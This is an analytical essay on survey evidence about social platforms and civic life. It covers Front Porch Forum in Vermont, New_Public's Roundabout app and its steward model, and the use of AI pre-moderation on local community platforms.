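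Its main finding is "platform ambivalence". Most people said platforms had made it easier to connect with friends and family (66 percent) and to find the information they need (63 percent), but most also said platforms had made it easier to spread misinformation (69 percent) and to harass or threaten people (66 percent). Only 30 percent trusted social media for news and information about politics, while 55 percent trusted search engines. In seven of the eight countries, people thought, on balance, that social media was good for them personally, but in four countries they thought it was bad for society.

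In both surveys, platforms did well on connecting people, but social media did badly on reliable information. Platforms were also weak on civic life in both. Only 36 percent of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey said platforms had made it easier to participate in politics, and most of the rest saw no difference.

The two studies seem to differ much more on how satisfied people are. The Reuters Institute found majorities for several benefits, while Stroud's team found no majority for anything. Much of that difference comes from the questions. The Reuters Institute asked whether platforms made things easier, which leads people to compare them with life before the platforms, and a service can make something easier without doing it well. Someone who found a school friend on Facebook might say the site made that easier and still not feel that she belongs there.

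The 2019 and 2024 surveys appear to differ on which users are more critical of the platforms. In 2019, younger and more conservative users gave lower performance ratings. In 2024, younger people were more trusting of platforms, with 41 percent of those aged 18 to 24 trusting social media for political information, compared with 22 percent of those over 55. People on the right were also generally more trusting than people on the left. The surveys covered different countries, and the 2019 survey measured performance on fourteen signals rather than trust in political information. Opinions may also have changed in five years, so the 2019 pattern may no longer hold.

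The Reuters Institute also asked about other institutions, a comparison that would have helped the Civic Signals project. On balance, people thought that social media divides society, by a margin of 13 points. The margin was 27 points for the news media, 29 for journalists and 55 for politicians. These results make the low scores in Stroud's surveys harder to interpret. The framework holds platforms to the standard of good public places, but nobody asked the same respondents to rate their town square or local library, so we don't know whether those would score above 50 percent.

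Some of its questions also made people choose. Respondents split almost evenly on whether platforms should offer only strong privacy settings or let users pick their own, and 69 percent thought that people should have to prove their identity to register for social media. That rule would put Esra'a Al Shafei, the Bahraini activist who appeared anonymously at the 2021 festival, in some danger, though many of its supporters would presumably also say that security of information is important.

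### Impressions and effects

Users are the best authority on some of the signals. If people say they don't feel safe on Facebook, they don't, and that is a problem for a company that wants to keep them, whatever its safety team believes. Users are much less able to judge whether information is reliable. The Reuters Institute warns that how much people trust a platform can be very different from how trustworthy it is. In its results, for example, search engines were the most trusted type of platform, but the institute cites research in which searching online to check misinformation could make people more likely to believe it.

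Users find it even harder to notice how platforms affect their behaviour. Browsing records, which the Reuters Institute also cites, show that platforms on average increase visits to news websites, because people click through to articles they would otherwise have missed. Users can't report this effect because they don't know what they would have read without the platform.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't settle the matter either. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans who regularly use X (formerly Twitter) have the strongest belief that citizens can influence the country. Regular users of Reddit, whose superusers praised its thoughtful conversation, are somewhat less likely than non-users to hold that belief strongly, even after Gallup accounted for demographic and political differences. People who already think they can change things may be drawn to X because politicians post there,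 so these findings don't show that X makes people hopeful or that thoughtful conversation makes them lose hope in politics.

The researchers' one claim about effects in 2021 was that spaces lacking several of the signals tend to be less successful and allow more harm. That may be true, but the surveys don't test it because they measured users' opinions of platforms, not what happened to the communities that used them.

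The performance scores are also old. Twitter has changed its owner, its name and much of its moderation since December 2019, so the scores its superusers gave it describe a service that no longer exists in that form. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025), which uses data from the American National Election Studies, documents a modest decline in the overall reach of social media and a growing share of Americans who use none. Some of the superusers of 2019 will have left, so a new survey would miss their opinions. A new survey would also need to cover chatbots, which 7 percent of the Reuters Institute's respondents were already using for political news in 2024.

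What people want has probably changed less. Importance ratings barely changed when much of life moved online during the pandemic, and they were similar in countries as different as Germany and Malaysia. But the follow-up came only seven months after the first survey, and nobody has asked those respondents the same questions since.

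## Local platforms: the Front Porch Forum study and Roundabout

Front Porch Forum, the Vermont network whose members rated it on the fourteen signals, is New_Public's favourite example of a healthy digital public space. It is about twenty years old and was designed before the framework existed. After studying it, New_Public began building Roundabout, its own app for towns, which copies parts of the Vermont design and changes others.

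### How Front Porch Forum works

The company runs about 200 forums, most of them for a single small town. Together they cover all of Vermont and a few border communities in New York and Massachusetts. Members sign up by location and post to their local forum, though they can read some nearby ones. People sell furniture, ask for a good plumber, look for lost pets and argue about the school budget.

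On Front Porch Forum, a professional moderator reads each post before it is published. Approved posts go out together in an "issue", by email, app and website. Most forums get about one issue a day, but the frequency ranges from one a week to three a day. Replies to the whole forum also wait for an issue, which prevents neighbours from trading insults in quick succession. Michael Wood-Lewis, the chief executive, wants members to spend five or ten minutes a day on the platform.

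Reading posts before publishing them can protect people. In a comment under *The Vermont miracle*, the New_Public newsletter article that announced the study, a reader described asking the forum for help on behalf of an elderly client, without naming him. Wood-Lewis wrote back that the forum couldn't publish the request because neighbours might work out who the man was and somebody might defraud him. A platform that waits for complaints would probably have left the post up.

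The company sells advertising, mostly to small local businesses and nonprofits, and targets it only by location. In 2024 it had 235,000 active members in a state with 270,000 households. Its staff of 30 includes 12 moderators, roughly one for every 20,000 members.

### What members reported

In February 2023, the Center for Media Engagement invited all of Front Porch Forum's roughly 230,000 members to take an online survey, through three rounds of emails and three forum postings. The survey offered a prize draw for a $300 grocery gift card. Of those invited, 13,473 started the survey and 11,465 finished it.

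Members rated Front Porch Forum above Facebook and Nextdoor, a commercial neighbourhood network, on all fourteen signals. The scores run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and only people who used a platform rated it. The table shows some of the scores Stroud and colleagues published. The last row is the unweighted average of all fourteen.

| Signal, as users rated it | Front Porch Forum | Facebook | Nextdoor |
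|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the local area | 4.36 | 2.79 | 3.25 |
| People treat each other humanely | 4.07 | 2.41 | 3.03 |
| Reliable information | 3.99 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Connected to other people and groups | 3.75 | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| Help in recovering from a crisis | 3.43 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| Thoughtful conversations | 3.11 | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| Access to people in power | 2.72 | 2.14 | 2.31 |
| Average of all fourteen | 3.64 | 2.60 | 2.88 |

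The forum's lead over Facebook is largest on humane treatment and reliable information, at 1.66 points each, and smallest on connection to other people, at 0.29. This is about what one would expect from the design, since moderators who read every post can stop abuse and some false claims, while Facebook also connects people with friends and relatives who live elsewhere.

Members were close to neutral about whether they were likely to have thoughtful conversations on the forum, and they leaned towards disagreeing that they could reach people in power there. The score for crisis help was also modest for a service that New_Public praises for its role in disasters. But the survey came before the 2023 and 2024 floods that New_Public mentions, so members might answer differently now.

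The researchers also asked what people had done in the past year or so because of something they saw on their forum. About 61 percent had attended a local event or public meeting, 53 percent had discussed local issues with a neighbour, and about 21 percent had volunteered locally. These reports of behaviour are more useful than ratings for judging how a platform affects a town, but they still depend on people knowing why they did something. Someone who goes to town meeting every March may have read the date on the forum this time but would have gone anyway.

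### Positive members and positive forums

Stroud and colleagues then ran regressions to see which of 26 attributes of members and forums were associated with higher ratings. A regression estimates the difference associated with one attribute while holding the others fixed, so it can compare, for example, two women of the same age and party who write different kinds of posts.

One of the attributes was positivity. The researchers used software to count the positive and negative words in each member's posts, then calculated a score for each member and an average for each forum. Members who wrote more positive posts rated the forum higher than less positive members did (a predicted average of 3.72 against 3.64), but members of more positive forums gave lower ratings than members of less positive ones (3.62 against 3.73).

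These findings are compatible. In any one town, people who write cheerful posts may like the forum a little more than their neighbours do, while the town as a whole likes its forum a little less than a town with more complaints does. Both differences are tiny, at 0.08 and 0.11 on a scale with four points between the bottom and the top. With a sample of more than 11,000, even differences this small can be statistically significant.

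Members of the more positive forums felt better informed about fewer local topics (3.63 out of seven on average, compared with 4.33 in the less positive forums) and found their forum less useful, but they felt a slightly stronger sense of community in their town.

I can think of two explanations. One is that a very positive forum may carry less news, because the software counts words and rates a post about a washed-out bridge or a string of break-ins as negative, even though neighbours need to know about it. The other is that people in close-knit towns may already hear the news from each other and have less need of a forum. The survey can't distinguish between them. The measure is also rough, since the researchers agreed with the software only 71.5 percent of the time when they checked 393 posts by hand.

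Either way, the result somewhat supports the Civic Signals team's decision to leave civility off its list, since making a forum more cheerful doesn't seem to make people value it more. But it doesn't support dropping moderation, because moderators had approved every post in the analysis, and even the least positive forums in Vermont are probably mild compared with X.

### How much the survey can show

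Only one member in twenty finished the survey, and those who did were clearly not typical. Some 63 percent said they opened and looked at every issue, and 34 percent had donated to the forum in the previous three years. Respondents were also older, more female and less Republican than Vermonters as a whole, with 47 percent aged 65 or over, 69 percent women and 8 percent Republicans.

The demographic skew probably matters less than it seems. Republicans' predicted rating of the forum was 3.52, only a little below the Democrats' 3.68, so adding more Republicans would barely change the average. The bigger worry is that enthusiastic members are overrepresented, because people who ignore the forum's emails also ignore its surveys. For the average of the whole membership to fall to Nextdoor's 2.88, the people who didn't respond would need to average about 2.84. That is possible, though many people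 who thought so little of the forum would presumably have left it.

The comparison with the other platforms is less reliable. Front Porch Forum's own members were rating it against its rivals, in a survey that the forum helped create and sent out. Some of them may have joined because they disliked Facebook. Only 1,224 people rated Nextdoor, compared with 12,985 for Front Porch Forum. That is enough for a precise average, but they were using Nextdoor in a state where most of their neighbours had chosen something else, and a neighbourhood network is less useful when few neighbours are on it. A fairer test would also ask Nextdoor users in a state such as Ohio to rate it.

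New_Public paid for the study, with support from the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network, and the study's lead author, Stroud, co-founded New_Public. Readers should know about these ties, but I don't think they are the main problem. The researchers published all fourteen scores, including the poor ones, and reported the awkward finding about positive forums.

The main problem is that a single survey of members can't establish cause, although New_Public wrote that the research found that the forum "actually strengthens communities". People who had belonged for more than ten years reported about one more civic action than newcomers, 3.14 against 2.15. The forum may have drawn them into town life, but people who care about town life are also likely to join early and stay. The survey had no comparison group of Vermonters without a forum.

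### From stewards to Roundabout

Wood-Lewis has no plans for a massive expansion. He compares the idea to turning a favourite local restaurant into a thousand-store chain and expecting the food to taste as good. Other towns mostly have a Facebook group or an email list run by a volunteer.

New_Public started with these volunteers, whom it calls stewards. In 2024 it set up a Local Lab to study them, along with an eight-week fellowship that came with a $1,000 stipend. Eight stewards or communities took part in two pilots, one about building relationships between stewards and the other about turning a group's posts into a weekly update. New_Public's *Lessons from stewards* describes its Community Stewards Guild, in which it also worked with five community builders for ten months.

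The stewards' problems were mostly social. Pariser told Nieman Lab that groups often erupt into conflict because nobody set clear rules, and somebody gets thrown out and then "wages a campaign". In some towns one group had split into, in effect, a Biden group and a Trump group. He thought moderators did better when they started good conversations, such as by asking members which neighbour deserved thanks that week, but dealing with trolls and spam used up their time. Doshi wanted stewards to eventually earn something from the work, since otherwise only people with spare income can afford to do it.

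Some problems came from the software. New_Public's *Exploring a new social product for local communities* quotes one person who complained that an announcement in a Facebook group was "off the page in an hour". Stroud and her center also ran a national survey of local online groups, and she found that people would like to use them for things like recommendations much more than they do.

Roundabout is New_Public's response. The *Roundabout* website describes it as an app for towns and city neighbourhoods of about 10,000 to 50,000 people that combines "the best of a local newspaper and a neighborhood Facebook group". Posts go into channels by topic, events go on a calendar, and advice that stays useful goes into local guides. The app also has a highlights page and an email newsletter, and users cannot follow each other, according to the slides in New_Public's *Connect with your community* (2026).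 A local steward starts and looks after each community.

New_Public's *Introducing Roundabout* lists the five places where private testing began in late 2025: Burlington in North Carolina, Richmond in Virginia, Lincoln County in Wisconsin, North Chattanooga in Tennessee and Conestoga Valley in Pennsylvania. Hundreds of people had answered an open call. New_Public chose stewards who had already brought people together where they lived, and places that differed in politics, demographics and wealth. Kyle, the steward in Wisconsin, is a librarian and parks commissioner who thought his local paper wasn't covering big questions about infrastructure. Suzi, in Pennsylvania, is a lieutenant in a volunteer fire company. For three months before testing, the stewards met New_Public's team three times a week to learn how to moderate, recruit members and find out what a community needs.

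By November 2026, Roundabout was running pilots in 11 communities with over 25,000 neighbours, according to Doshi and colleagues. That is about 2,300 people per community, which is respectable for an app that was in private testing a year earlier. If the figure counts everyone who signed up, the number of regular users will be lower. New_Public says the app is delivering real value in people's lives, but it has reported only the pilots' size, and we can't tell from that whether neighbours in Burlington trust each other more than before.

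The Vermont survey can't fill that gap, because the two services differ in moderation and size. Front Porch Forum relies on paid company moderators, while Roundabout relies on a steward in each place. Roundabout's communities are also larger than the average Vermont forum, which has about 1,200 members. In the survey, the busiest forums got lower ratings than the quietest, 3.55 against 3.84, a much bigger difference than either of those for positivity. Members of busy forums did feel better informed and more connected to their towns, so size isn't simply bad. Roundabout's channels may help by letting people skip what doesn't interest them.

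### Growing steward by steward

Trei Brundrett, who co-founded Vox Media and now leads Roundabout as New_Public's "founder in residence", told Doshi in the same conversation that he wants to move fast because he thinks loneliness and distrust are urgent problems. But he said success depends on finding and supporting good stewards, so "we have to go slowly, steward by steward". He said a startup that put growth above everything else could never work this way.

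This could be slow. For one American in a hundred to live in a place with a Roundabout, New_Public would need about 110 communities of 30,000 people, ten times as many as it has. If each new steward needed as much training as the first group, New_Public would have to hire many trainers. It could shorten the training, but it considers the training essential. New_Public is offering to support new launches throughout 2027.

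Working with institutions that already have an audience is one way to go faster. Chicago Public Media, which owns the radio station WBEZ and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, received the domain chicago.com as a gift from a local foundation and planned to open a community site there in September 2026. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Chicago Public Media readies chicago.com, a citywide community hub* that Front Porch Forum was one of the models for the site. In a survey of more than 1,000 Chicagoans, 37 percent had trouble finding information about their neighbourhoods, compared with 27 percent for national news.

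The site's neighbourhood communities run on Roundabout, according to the commentary *Chicago's social network is a huge bet for news*. Reporters can join them to answer questions and learn what to cover. Roundabout bans the "suspicious person" posts that Nextdoor became notorious for, because so many of them were racist. It uses AT Protocol, the open standard behind the social network Bluesky, so other people could eventually build communities that connect to Chicago's. The network could then grow without New_Public recruiting every steward, but New_Public would have less say over who the stewards are.

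Brundrett's experience led New_Public to create an Entrepreneur in Residence programme to bring in founders who want to build similar products. The founders will work as a cohort because Brundrett and Doshi have both found it lonely to build a company around a social mission. In November 2026 New_Public was still hiring someone to run the programme.

### Moderating with AI

Roundabout took its approach to AI from the Public Spaces Incubator, New_Public's project with public broadcasters. CBC/Radio-Canada, Germany's ZDF, Belgium's RTBF and Switzerland's SRG SSR were the first four, and Germany's ARD and Australia's ABC joined later. The broadcasters wanted to fix the comments on news sites. According to New_Public's *Designing Public Conversation*, the loudest people there post as often as they like, most people never post, and moderators step in after the damage is done. When New_Public (2024)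 released the first prototypes, Pariser called them "basic representations of our ideas". By October 2025 the broadcasters were testing some of the tools in public.

*Fostering Civic Discourse* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union's page for a talk on the project, gives the project's motto as "Civility by Design". That is odd for a project descended from Civic Signals, though a public broadcaster has reason to want polite comments under its name.

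The Incubator's tools include AI pre-moderation, in which software checks a comment before it appears. Brundrett said his team had borrowed this and expanded it for local use. Doshi had told Nieman Lab in 2024 that software could approve clearly acceptable comments, block clearly unacceptable ones, and send doubtful ones to a person. In most cases, it could also check whether someone asking to join lives in the town. This would give stewards more time for work that only a neighbour can do.

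Front Porch Forum gets a similar check by paying 12 people to read everything, which a volunteer in Wisconsin can't do alone, so I think there is a good case for using AI here. The risk is that it will misjudge which posts are doubtful. The request for help that Wood-Lewis turned down was polite and broke no obvious rule, and it was dangerous only because of what neighbours could infer from it. A capable model might well notice this if instructed to look for it, but a filter for abuse alone would let the post through without alerting the steward.

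Brundrett said that Roundabout's members also have questions about AI and want to understand how his team is using it. A member whose post disappears will want to know whether a neighbour or a program stopped it, and whom to ask for a review.
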